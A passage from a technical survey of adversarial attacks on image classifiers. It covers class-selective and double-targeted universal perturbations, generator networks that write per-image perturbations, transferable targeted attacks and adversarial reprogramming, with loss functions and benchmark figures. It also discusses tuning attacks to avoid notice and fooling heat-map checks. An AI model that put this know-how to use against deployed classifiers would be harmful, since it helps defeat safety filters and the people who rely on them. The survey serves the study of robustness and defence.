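The perturbation lowers the logit of class j relative to the average of the others. Suppose there are two pixels and three classes with weight rows (2, −1), (0, 3) and (−2, 1). For the first class, the mean of the other rows is (−1, 2), and subtracting (2, −1) gives (−3, 3). The perturbation therefore lowers the first pixel by ε and raises the second by ε, so the first logit falls by 3ε and the other two rise by 3ε.

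With an L-infinity budget of 10, these patterns fooled five ImageNet networks on 34 to 52 percent of images, compared with 8 to 10 percent for random perturbations. The fooling rate varied widely between classes. On VGG-16 it averaged 46 percent, but it was below 20 percent for 77 classes and above 80 percent for 37.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to know each image's class. They suggest that an attacker could instead add one class's pattern to every image, to stop a filter from ever answering "indecent", for example. But nothing in the formula protects the other classes. (According to the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues, class-wise patterns can also help train more robust networks.)

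More recent work on medical images suggests that knowing the class may not help much. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that classifies tissue samples with 97.4 percent accuracy. A pattern computed for one tissue class cut accuracy on that class to 1.4 percent on the training images but only to 29.8 percent on new ones. A pattern for all classes cut accuracy on new images to 12.3 percent. The two attacks used different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the class. Wang and colleagues also describe the class-specific patterns as having little effect on other tissue types. This is surprising, because the loss they describe has no term that protects other tissues, and in experiments on ordinary photographs such patterns damaged other classes too.

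### Disturbing a chosen group of classes

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, computed a perturbation using only images from five chosen classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. It lowered accuracy by 63.2 percentage points on those five classes and by 53.7 points on the other 95, because it exploited a weakness that most classes share.

They therefore included images from the spared classes in the search and gave them their own part of the loss:

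L = α · L_source + β · L_spared

L_source = max( Z_c(x + v) − maxᵢ≠c Zᵢ(x + v), 0 )

c is the label the network gave the image before the attack, and Z is a logit. L_source measures how far the logit for c exceeds the next highest logit, and it is zero once the image is misclassified. L_spared is the ordinary classification loss for a perturbed image from a spared class, with c as the correct label. Minimising the sum pushes the network to misclassify source images while keeping its original labels for spared images. The researchers call the result a class-discriminative universal perturbation.

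The balance between the two parts depends on how many images of each kind the search uses. With five source classes out of 100, random sampling takes only one image in 20 from a source class. The spared images then dominate, and the pattern has little effect, with accuracy drops of 8.0 and 1.8 points. When the researchers drew half of every batch from the source classes, the drops were 48.8 and 17.3 points.

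The limit of zero in L_source is just as important. Replacing L_source with the ordinary classification loss, which keeps rewarding further damage to images that are already misclassified, lowered accuracy by 60.4 points on the source classes and 50.5 points on the others. The attack on the source classes was stronger, but the perturbation was barely selective.

On ImageNet, they attacked groups of three related classes with an L-infinity budget of 15. These are the accuracy drops for ResNet-152:

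| Source classes | Drop on source classes | Drop on spared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.7 points | 16.1 points |
| Sharks | 61.3 | 12.9 |
| Frogs | 48.0 | 17.2 |
| Racket, radiator, radio | 44.0 | 14.4 |
| Space objects | 36.7 | 16.7 |

The aircraft pattern is selective. It reduces the network's accuracy from 86.0 to about 7 percent on aircraft and from 78.3 to about 62 percent on the other 997 classes. But someone who measures the network's overall accuracy would notice a 16-point loss across that many classes. Selectivity can also fail almost completely. On VGG-16, the pattern for space objects reduces accuracy by 20.0 points on the source classes and 18.5 points on the spared classes.

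The attack becomes less selective with more source classes. On CIFAR-100, going from five source classes to 20 reduced the accuracy drop on the source classes from 49.0 to 35.3 points and increased it on the spared classes from 16.5 to 22.1. Selectivity also weakens when a pattern is applied to another network. The aircraft pattern for ResNet-152 lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 54.7 points on aircraft and 25.4 on other images. The VGG-16 pattern had almost no effect on ResNet-152, either on aircraft or on other images.

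### Moving one class to one label

The class-discriminative attack is untargeted, so the attacker chooses which classes are misclassified but not the labels they are given. *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2019) had already tried to control both, with patterns that turn one source class into one target label, such as airships into school buses. The KAIST group then adapted its class-discriminative method to the same task in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a pattern that makes a car classify "turn right" signs as "turn left" but doesn't change how it classifies other signs.

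It may seem odd that one fixed pattern can treat classes differently at all. A simple example shows how it can. Suppose a pattern always lowers the "photocopier" logit by 6, raises the "castle" logit by 3 and leaves every other logit alone:

| Image | Leading logit and "castle" logit, clean | With the pattern | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| photocopier | photocopier 14, castle 6 | photocopier 8, castle 9 | castle |
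| teapot | teapot 13, castle 6 | teapot 13, castle 9 | teapot |
| church | church 11, castle 9 | church 11, castle 12 | castle |

Lowering the "photocopier" logit only matters for photocopiers, so this part of the pattern is selective. Raising the "castle" logit affects every image, and the church becomes a castle because its "church" and "castle" logits were already close. If the pattern raised "castle" by only 1, the church would keep its label, but so would the photocopier, with a "photocopier" logit of 8 against 7 for "castle". In a real network, the changes in the logits also vary from image to image, which gives the search more options, but changing the chosen class still conflicts with leaving the others alone.

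The double targeted loss is:

L = L_source + α · L_spared

L_source = max( Z_c(x + v) − maxᵢ≠c Zᵢ(x + v), 0 ) + max( maxᵢ≠t Zᵢ(x + v) − Z_t(x + v), −D )

The first term of L_source comes from the class-discriminative attack and pushes the original label c out of first place. The second is the clamped loss from the group's attack that forces one label on all images, with D in place of κ. L_spared is again the ordinary classification loss that keeps spared images at their original labels, and α sets its weight.

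Clamping also protects the spared classes here. Without it, the search could keep raising the "castle" score on photocopier images that already get that label, which would raise the score on other images too. When Benz and colleagues increased D, the success rate on source images rose and then levelled off. The share of other images sent to the target label kept growing almost in proportion to D, so a large D mostly adds unwanted errors.

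The search is similar to the 2020 method for forcing one label on all images, but it takes 500 steps, draws half of each batch from the source class and half from the other classes, and limits the perturbation's L-infinity norm to 15.

Benz and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen pairs of source class and target label on each of five datasets. They report the share of source-class images that receive the target label and the share of images from other classes that do, often called leakage. On ImageNet, the share for source-class images averaged about 75 percent over four networks, and leakage averaged about 16 percent.

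Without L_spared, nearly all source images received the target label, but so did 74.5 percent of the other images on ImageNet and 98.7 percent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A perturbation computed only from photocopier images would thus cause most images of other classes to be labeled as castles too. This agrees with the group's earlier finding that a targeted universal perturbation acts as a feature of the target class. L_spared has to make the effect of that feature depend on the rest of the image again.

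Leakage varied widely between datasets. It was around 30 percent for satellite images and for household objects used in robotics research, with more than 94 percent of source images classified as the target. On German traffic signs, one pattern converted every source sign but only 1.1 percent of the others. Benz and colleagues suggest that this is because signs of the same type look so alike.

Akhtar and colleagues found something similar with faces. Their patterns made a face recognition network mistake one person for another in 81.6 percent of new photographs, with leakage of 1.9 percent. They suspect this is because faces fill most of each picture, leaving little irrelevant background that the pattern could rely on. In both cases the source images have a lot in common, so a pattern can depend on features that nearly all of them share. ImageNet classes are more varied. The 2019 method averaged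 79 percent success and 31 percent leakage on the same four ImageNet networks that Benz and colleagues attacked, with the same budget. The later method had about half the leakage and slightly less success, though the two groups used different pairs of classes.

### The trade-off between effect and selectivity

An attacker can choose between success and leakage by changing α. Benz and colleagues used α = 1 in their main experiments and then tried other values. Each cell gives the share of source images that received the target label, followed by the share of other images that did:

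| α | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% / 68.4% | 98.0% / 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% / 37.8% | 94.0% / 31.5% |
| 1 | 84.6% / 28.0% | 94.0% / 21.4% |
| 2 | 70.8% / 15.3% | 90.0% / 9.0% |
| 10 | 29.4% / 5.1% | 0.0% / 0.1% |

At α = 0.1, the sparing term has little weight, and the pattern converts most images of every class to the target class. At α = 10 on ImageNet, the term has so much weight that the attack fails. The remaining 0.1 percent success rate is about the share of validation images that belong to the target class anyway.

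Between these extremes, raising α on ImageNet reduces leakage much more than it reduces success. Going from α = 0.1 to α = 2 lowers leakage by 51.6 percentage points and the success rate by 8. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the attack succeeds on 45 images instead of 49. On CIFAR-10, the same change reduces leakage by a similar amount but lowers the success rate by 27.2 points.

The ImageNet column probably shows an easy case, since its success rate of 94.0 percent at α = 1 is well above the average of about 75 percent over the ten pairs. Even so, α = 2 looks like a better choice than α = 1 for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, because it more than halves the leakage and the attack fails on only two more source images.

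A leakage of 9.0 percent still affects many images. If the attacker added this pattern to all 50,000 validation images, the network would give the target label to 45 source images and about 4,500 others. Without the pattern, it would give that label to roughly 50. Counting how often the network predicts each label would therefore reveal the attack. The problem is less severe when there are few classes or when the source class makes up much of the network's input.

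Using fewer training images also reduces leakage, but with a larger drop in success. With 50 images per class instead of 1,000, success on ImageNet fell from 96.0 to 50.0 percent and leakage from 17.7 to 2.9 percent.

### Several source classes, and patches

Benz and colleagues extended the attack to three source classes with one shared target label, for example making a network classify wigs, photocopiers and flagpoles as castles. On VGG-16, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2, an average of 67 to 70 percent of source images reached the target label, and leakage was 26 to 29 percent. With one source class, the overall averages were about 75 percent success and 16 percent leakage. Adding classes therefore reduced success somewhat and selectivity much more, probably because a pattern that works on three unrelated kinds of object can rely less on the features of any one of them.

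They also tried to send several source classes to different target labels, but mentioned only preliminary results with "limited success". In a 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, considered it unlikely that one perturbation could do this.

Printed patches were even less selective. Benz and colleagues trained circular patches that made VGG-16 classify hammers as hummingbirds, screwdrivers as go-karts and coffee mugs as chocolate sauce. The patches worked on 80 to 96 percent of images of the source classes, but also on 42 to 45 percent of images of other classes. This is probably because a patch can be much more prominent than the object beside it, so the object has less influence on the classification.

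### Errors that the leakage figure leaves out

The leakage figure counts only images that receive the target label. If the photocopier pattern makes the network classify a lion as a dog, this new mistake on a spared class does not increase leakage. Suppose that among 100 spared images, 16 are labelled as castles, 20 receive other wrong labels and 64 keep their original labels. Leakage is 16 percent, although the pattern has changed 36 percent of the labels.

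Benz and colleagues report neither the accuracy on the spared classes nor the share of their labels that changed, so their results do not show the attack's total damage. The sparing term penalises every kind of error on spared images, which should limit the other mistakes. But the class-discriminative attack, with the same sparing term and budget on ImageNet, still lowered accuracy on the spared classes by between 12.9 and 20.4 points without favouring any target label. The true disturbance under the double targeted attack could therefore be well above 16 percent.

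*Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that aims to make a network misclassify images of one class as one target class, for example dogs as geese. It also aims to fool an observer who checks heat maps showing which parts of an image led to the network's answer. Its loss includes a term that keeps the heat map close to the original, so that it still highlights the dog. The attack succeeded on an average of 74 percent of source images.

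Abdukhamidov and colleagues define leakage as the share of images from other classes that the network misclassifies in any way. They report an average of 33 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for the 2019 attack. This measure also counts mistakes that the network would have made without the attack. The four networks they tested misclassify between 22 and 29 percent of ImageNet images without any attack. If the test included images that the networks already misclassify, the attack may have added only about 8 points. Abdukhamidov and colleagues did select images that the networks classified correctly and with confidence, but it is unclear whether they applied this filter to the test images.

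The ordinary fooling ratio, computed only on the spared classes, would avoid both problems because it counts exactly the labels that the pattern changes.

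## Generator networks that write a new perturbation for each input

A fixed pattern that must change one class and spare the others has to do both with the same pixel values. An attacker can avoid this compromise by giving each image its own perturbation. Per-image attacks do so, but every new image needs a new search with gradients from a model. A generator network moves that search into a training phase. The attacker trains it once, and it then turns each new image into a perturbation in a single pass, with no further access to the model. (An attack can also be input-aware in another sense, where one fixed pattern has different effects on different images.)

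### One design for four attacks

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same design for universal and image-dependent perturbations, both targeted and untargeted. Its usual generator is the kind of network used to turn photographs into paintings. The first layers shrink the input to a coarser grid of features, the middle layers transform those features, and the last layers enlarge the result to the size of the image.

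For an image-dependent attack, the generator receives the image. For a universal attack, it receives one pattern of random noise that stays the same throughout training, so it has only one output. The attacker can keep that output as the universal perturbation and discard the generator. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The generator G turns its input z, either the image or the noise, into a raw pattern G(z).
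2. The attacker scales the pattern to the budget ε: r = G(z) · min(1, ε/‖G(z)‖).
3. The attacker adds r to a training image and clips the sum to valid pixel values.
4. The classifier processes the result, and the gradient of the loss updates the generator. The classifier's own weights do not change.

Scaling keeps the proportions of the pattern. With an L-infinity budget of 10, raw values of 25, 10 and −5 become 10, 4 and −2. Clipping each value would instead give 10, 10 and −5.

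The losses use the cross-entropy H, which for a label c is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to c:

untargeted: minimise −log H(correct label)

targeted: minimise log H(target label)

The outer logarithm in the untargeted loss reduces the reward for pushing an image further once the classifier is wrong. Raising H from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by the same amount as raising it from 10 to 20. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried an untargeted version that aims for the class the classifier rates least likely, and got similar results.

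### Universal and image-dependent results at the same budget

Because the design and budget are the same, these experiments show fairly directly what an attacker loses by using one pattern for all images. The table gives results on ImageNet's validation images with an L-infinity budget of 10:

| Attack | Universal | Image-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, Inception-v3, average of ten labels | 52.0% | 89.1% |
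| Targeted, Inception-v3, "knot" | 63.6% | 95.0% |
| Targeted, Inception-v3, "teapot" | 62.2% | 90.6% |
| Untargeted, Inception-v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Untargeted, VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Untargeted, VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |

The gap is large for targeted attacks. The two averages may come from different sets of ten labels, but a direct comparison is possible for "knot" and "teapot", where the gaps are 31 and 28 points.

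For untargeted attacks, the gap between image-specific and universal perturbations depends on the network, and on VGG-16 the universal perturbation was slightly more effective. This must be a result of training, because a generator that receives the image could still produce the universal perturbation every time. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that their untargeted generators did learn simple patterns that fool the network on most images. Fitting the perturbation to the image apparently adds little on some networks when any wrong answer will do.

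The gap between universal and image-dependent perturbations also shrinks as the budget grows. The researchers attacked a segmentation network, trying to make it output the same false map of a street scene for every picture. With a budget of 5, 79.5 percent of pixels matched the false map under the universal perturbation and 87.0 percent under the image-dependent ones. With a budget of 20, the figures were 97.2 and 98.2 percent.

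### Generators of universal patterns

It is less clear whether a generator finds better universal patterns than a direct search does. With an L2 budget of 2,000, the generator's patterns fooled VGG-19 on 94.9 percent of images, ten points more than the 2017 algorithm. They fooled ResNet-152 on only 79.5 percent, nine points less than the 2017 algorithm.

*Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2021) describes a change to the loss intended to improve transfer between networks. The researchers compared several networks' average responses to the same images, layer by layer, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. The similarity between ResNet-152 and VGG-16 was 0.57 in the first layer and 0.01 by the sixth. They therefore added a term that rewards strong activations in the first layer only, where different networks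 are most alike.

Their pattern for ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 86.2 percent of images, compared with 70.5 percent for the earlier generator. Their pattern for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on 36.3 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for the 2017 algorithm. They tested patterns made without the first-layer term only on the networks those patterns were made for, so the results do not show how much of the improved transfer comes from that term.

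Hashemi and colleagues also report an average targeted success of 66.6 percent over ten labels and compare it with the 52.0 percent of Poursaeed and colleagues. These figures do not show which method is stronger, because the 52.0 percent is for Inception-v3, which is not one of the four networks Hashemi and colleagues used.

### What the attacker gives up

An attacker can compute a fixed pattern in advance and add it to images without looking at them. With an image-dependent generator, the attacker must run the generator on each image and replace the original before the model receives it. A sticker on a camera lens cannot do this, so the attacker must either control the connection between the camera and the model or be the person who submits the image.

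The attacker also needs enough time to generate each perturbation. Poursaeed and colleagues report an average of 0.28 milliseconds per image for the attack on Inception-v3, compared with several minutes for the strongest per-image searches. The 0.28-millisecond average probably understates the delay for a single image, because two generators took 133 and 336 milliseconds on their segmentation images, which have at most about ten times as many pixels, with the same type of graphics processor. To perturb every frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second, an attacker has only about 33 milliseconds per frame.

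In return, the attacker gets a perturbation that fits the image, which adds about 30 points for a targeted attack on a known network. This advantage does not always carry over to unknown networks. In the "hen" tests, the single UnivIntruder pattern did slightly better than the generator CGNC.

### The target label as a second input

Each of the first generators could force only one label, so an attacker who wanted to reach any ImageNet class needed 1,000 of them. Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, made the target label a second input to the generator. During training they gave each image a random target label, and the loss was lower when the classifier assigned that label to the altered image. A second term in the loss kept the altered image close to the original. After training, the attacker can choose a target for each image.

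They tried two ways of combining the label with the image features. One adds a layer to the stack of features for each class, filled with ones for the target class and zeros for the rest. The other converts the label into a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature channel and multiplies the channel by that weight, so different labels emphasise different channels. If the image gives three channels the values 2, 5 and 1, and a label's weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the decoder receives 1.8, 0.5 and 0.5.

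Both versions made the network they were trained against predict the chosen label in 98 to 99 percent of cases on ImageNet, with ten random targets for each of 5,000 images. The perturbation budget was an L2 norm of about 3,880 for a 224-by-224 image, nearly twice the 2,000 used in the 2017 experiments.

Han and colleagues trained one generator for 280,000 steps, while training 1,000 separate generators would take 120 million steps in total. But the chosen label rarely transferred to a different family of networks. The first version, trained against VGG-16, forced the chosen label on VGG-19 in 66.8 percent of cases and on ResNet-152 in 2.5 percent. The "sea lion" patterns failed in much the same way a year later.

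### Making chosen labels transfer

In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argued that perturbations transfer poorly when the loss is based on the target label, because such a loss pushes an image across the surrogate's decision boundary, and other networks have different boundaries. They instead trained the generator to make the surrogate respond to perturbed images as it does to real photographs of the target class.

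Suppose a network typically gives sea lion photographs probabilities of 80 percent for "sea lion", 15 percent for "otter" and 5 percent for everything else. One perturbed image gets 98, 1 and 1 percent, and another gets 80, 14 and 6 percent. The ordinary loss is lower for the first image, at 0.02 against 0.22. Naseer and colleagues instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and summed it in both directions. This loss is much lower for the second image, at about 0.003 against 0.48, because that image also has the otter-like features of a real sea lion. They applied the same loss to rotated, cropped and recoloured versions of the images, and added a term that matches the similarities between images within a batch.

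Their method used VGG-19 as the surrogate and made WideResNet, a wider relative of ResNet, assign the chosen label to 32.6 percent of images. The best earlier generator reached 8.4 percent and the best per-image search 2.0 percent. Each of their generators still worked for only one target label.

Later generators accept several targets and transfer better. The next table gives average success on six networks other than the surrogate, with eight target labels and a budget of 16/255. Most figures come from *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), and those for the "2D label" method come from *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

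| Attack | Targets per generator | Surrogate Inception-v3 | Surrogate ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-universality, a per-image search | no generator | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | one | 36.2% | 35.1% |
| Naseer and colleagues | one | 31.1% | 60.1% |
| C-GSP, label as a list of zeros and a one | several | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| CGNC, label as a CLIP text vector | several | 52.8% | 58.4% |
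| 2D label, Liu and colleagues | several | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| Dual-Flow, Chen and colleagues | several | 74.0% | 70.8% |

Every generator does far better against other models than the per-image search, although that search succeeds on more than 95 percent of images on the surrogate. A search on one image can exploit any quirk of the surrogate, whereas a generator must find changes that work across its whole training set.

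Results still depend heavily on the surrogate. The method of Naseer and colleagues is much better than the 2017 generator when the surrogate is ResNet-152 but slightly worse when it is Inception-v3. Success rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the network under attack. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow succeeds on 85.7 percent of images against DenseNet-121 and 56.1 percent against Inception-ResNet-v2.

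Liu and colleagues argue that a perturbation transfers better if it contains more features of the target and more complete ones. They noticed that CGNC's pattern for "barometer" lacked the pointer and scale. Their generator therefore receives the label as a small two-dimensional grid, which the image generator Stable Diffusion produces from the class name and which preserves some spatial structure. During training they also blank out random blocks of the perturbation, so that the remaining parts have to work on their own. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, performance drops by about 6 points when CGNC's text vector replaces the grid and by about 9 when CGNC's way of blanking out blocks replaces theirs, so the new label format accounts for only part of the improvement.

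Dual-Flow carries out the attack with Stable Diffusion, a model that creates pictures by gradually turning noise into an image and can also run in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues first use the original model to move a photograph a quarter of the way towards noise, in six steps. A retrained copy, given the name of the target class, then turns the result back into an image in six more steps. This image keeps the photograph's layout and colours but resembles the target, and the attacker clips each pixel value to within 16 of the original. The process takes twelve passes through a large network instead of one through a small one, but it still needs no gradients from any classifier.

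When Chen and colleagues gave the classifiers only the perturbation, scaled to the full range of pixel values, six networks other than the surrogate recognised the target class in 55 to 81 percent of cases. They did so in 3 to 22 percent of cases with CGNC's perturbations. This resembles the 2020 finding that a targeted universal perturbation is itself a feature of the target class. Transfer may therefore depend more on how well the generator draws the target than on how well the perturbation fits the photograph.

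Using one model for several target labels seems to reduce transfer, at least on ImageNet. With the Inception-v3 surrogate, CGNC's average rises from 52.8 to 70.0 percent when the attacker specialises a copy for each label, and Dual-Flow's rises from 74.0 to 76.8 percent. Han and colleagues found the opposite on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where a generator for all labels transferred better than single-label generators trained for equally long.

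Generators can also produce sparse perturbations, which change only a limited number of pixels. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a 2022 generator, TSAA, that produces a mask of the pixels to change and their new values. TSAA is much faster than gradient-based sparse attacks and transfers better. A 2026 method, GPG, improves transfer by making the new values resemble perturbations that projected gradient descent produces for particular classes.

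### Unseen targets and other kinds of images

A generator that accepts a label will probably work only for labels it was trained on. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) trained several generators on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them with the other 800 as targets. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, C-GSP succeeded at most 0.15 percent of the time on any network, about the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. CGNC stayed below 2.5 percent, even though it uses CLIP, which can turn any class name into a vector. When CGNC's attacks caused a misclassification, the new label was one of the 200 training classes about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for random noise. The generator had evidently learned to produce particular classes rather than to follow a description.

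The generator can also take an example picture of the target as input, as in *AIM* (2025) and the method of Gonçalves and colleagues. Gonçalves and colleagues' generator combines the features of the photograph and the target picture position by position. The loss compares the surrogate's middle-layer responses to the perturbed image and the target picture on a 14-by-14 grid. Later layers worked less well for unseen classes, probably because their features are more specific to the training classes.

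With the ResNet-50 surrogate, this method's success rate for unseen classes was 63.3 percent on the surrogate itself and 56.9 percent on ResNet-152, but only 7.0 percent on Inception-v3 and 8.9 percent on the transformer ViT. Training against three surrogates at once raised success on unseen classes by about 10 points. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method handles unseen classes, because the surrogate was an ImageNet classifier whose features had presumably been shaped by all 1,000 classes, including the 800 the generator never trained on.

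Gonçalves and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier claims that generators work across kinds of images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, describes a generator that trains on paintings or cartoons and then attacks ImageNet photographs. But if the generator's training loss comes from a classifier trained on ImageNet, the attacker has still indirectly used the supposedly unknown data.

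For a stricter test, they trained both the surrogate and the generator on ImageNet only and attacked classifiers for other datasets. These are the results with the ResNet-50 surrogate, where "chance" is the rate expected if the answers had no connection to the target:

| Dataset attacked | Chance | CGNC | Gonçalves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits (SVHN) | 10% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
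| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| STL-10, ten classes of objects | 10% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-50 classifier | 0.5% | 0.5% | 9.1% |

The new method clearly has some control over which label the classifier predicts for digits, birds and CIFAR-100, but hardly any for CIFAR-10. On STL-10 it does worse than chance, most likely because many images kept their original labels.

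Training is still slow. For 200 target classes on one graphics processor, CGNC took about 277 hours and the method of Gonçalves and colleagues about 73. If an attacker could instead compute each perturbation directly in one second, even the generator that trains faster would save time only after about 260,000 images.

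## Early fixed patterns that gave different inputs different answers: reprogramming and multi-attacks

A generator can fit its perturbation to each image, but the attacker has to run it for each one. A fixed pattern adds the same pixel values to every image, so any difference between the forced answers has to come from how the network combines the pattern with the image. Two early methods showed that a fixed pattern can force different answers for different images. Adversarial reprogramming (2018) uses one pattern to make an image classifier perform a different task, such as reading digits. Multi-attacks (2023) use one pattern to make a classifier give each image on a list the label the attacker chose for it.

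### Why a linear model rules this out

Take a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, where the sign of f gives the class. Adding a fixed pattern v gives:

f(x + v) = f(x) + w·v

Adding v shifts the score by w·v for every image. If f(x₁) > 0 > f(x₂), swapping the two labels would require both w·v < −f(x₁) < 0 and w·v > −f(x₂) > 0. No v can do this, because w·v would have to be both negative and positive.

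With the earlier two-pixel classifier, where w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the image (0.6, 0.8) scores 3 and the image (0.2, 0.1) scores −1. The pattern (−0.6, −0.6) shifts both scores by −4.2, to −1.2 and −5.2, which changes only the first label. The pattern (0.2, 0.2) shifts both by 1.4, to 4.4 and 0.4, which changes only the second label. With any pattern added to both images, the first still scores 4 more than the second, so no pattern can swap their labels.

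With more than two classes, a fixed pattern can do slightly more against a linear model. In the earlier photocopier example, constant shifts to the logits turned photocopiers into castles and left teapots unchanged. But a pattern still cannot swap two classes or move several classes around a cycle. Turning whales into trucks, trucks into lions, and lions into whales would require it to raise the "truck" logit by more than "whale", "lion" by more than "truck", and "whale" by more than "lion", which is impossible.

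Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) used the same argument in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* to explain why their attack needs a nonlinear network. In a linear model, a fixed pattern can favour one class over another but cannot change how the model processes the rest of the input. The gradient-sign method, by contrast, relies on networks being nearly linear.

A very small nonlinear network is enough to escape the argument. Let the input be a single number x and the score be:

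f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1

Each max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of these networks, which outputs zero when its input is negative. The input 2 scores 1 and the input 0.5 scores −0.5. Adding −2 to both gives 0 and −1.5, which score −1 and 0.5, so the labels swap. The pattern turns off the first unit for both inputs but turns on the second unit only for 0.5.

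Adding a fixed pattern to the input has the same effect as changing the biases of the network's first layer, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted input. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that a wide enough network with one hidden layer and fixed random weights can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function if one adjusts only those biases. In their experiments, a single random network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image classification tasks, each with its own set of biases, and did about as well as a fully trained network on most of them.

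An attacker has less freedom than this, because a pattern added to the 784-pixel images in those experiments has only 784 adjustable values, while Williams and colleagues adjusted 32,000 biases independently. The proof also requires extremely wide layers. It therefore makes reprogramming plausible but does not guarantee that a suitable pattern exists for a given network.

### A frame that makes an image classifier count

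Elsayed and colleagues wanted a network trained on ImageNet to do a task of their own choosing. They placed a small image from the new task in the centre of a large one and computed the surrounding frame, which they called an adversarial program:

X_adv = X̃ + P, where P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X̃ is the small image on a blank background. W is an array of adjustable numbers, and M is a mask that is 0 in the centre and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, the full range of the rescaled pixel values, so the frame can take any colour. The mask keeps the small image visible, but the method does not depend on the mask.

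The attacker also needs a way to read the answers. In the counting task, the small images contained between one and ten white squares, and the researchers assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten possible counts. "Tench" meant one square, "goldfish" two, "white shark" three, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten. The search for the frame then solves:

minimise −log P(h(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

Here h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for the correct answer y, and P(h(y) | X_adv) is the probability the network gives it. The last term penalizes large values of W to reduce overfitting. The attacker uses gradient descent to minimize the average loss over many small images, as in a targeted universal attack, except that the target depends on the image. Afterwards the attacker only has to place each new image in the frame and translate the network's label back into an answer.

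The counting images were 36 pixels wide in a 299-pixel square, so the frame covered about 98.5 percent of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues computed a separate frame for each network and task. These are the accuracies on test images, with the last column showing the same networks with random weights:

| Network | Counting | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, shuffled pixels | MNIST, untrained network |
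|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% | 97.09% | 45.39% |
| Inception-v4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% | 97.15% | 18.61% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% | 96.83% | 11.35% |
| ResNet-V2-152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% | 96.91% | 10.32% |
| ResNet-V2-101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% | 96.78% | 17.56% |
| ResNet-V2-50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% | 97.17% | 93.25% |

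The digit frames work on digits that were not used to find them, with training and test accuracy differing by at most 0.6 percentage points. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the frame is up to four points more accurate on training images than on test images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is much lower than on digits, roughly what a simple fully connected network would achieve.

The strokes and edges that digits share with ordinary photographs cannot explain the networks' success on digits. When the researchers shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way, which destroys all visible shapes, accuracy barely changed, and on four of the six networks it rose.

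Training a network on perturbed images did not prevent reprogramming either. An Inception-v3 network trained this way classified digits with 97.52 percent accuracy when reprogrammed, almost exactly the same as the undefended network. Such training makes a network resistant to small changes to ordinary photographs, but the frame is a very large change around a different kind of image.

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, extended reprogramming to text. Because an attacker cannot add a pattern of numbers to words, they learned a fixed rule that replaces each word or character, depending on its neighbours, with one from the attacked model's vocabulary. They also gave a version that needs only the model's answers to queries.

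### What makes a network reprogrammable

In the 2018 experiment, five of the six untrained networks did badly, which suggested that reprogramming depends on what a network has learned. Elsayed and colleagues also mentioned a simpler possibility, that the random weights were badly scaled. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) found good evidence for the scaling explanation.

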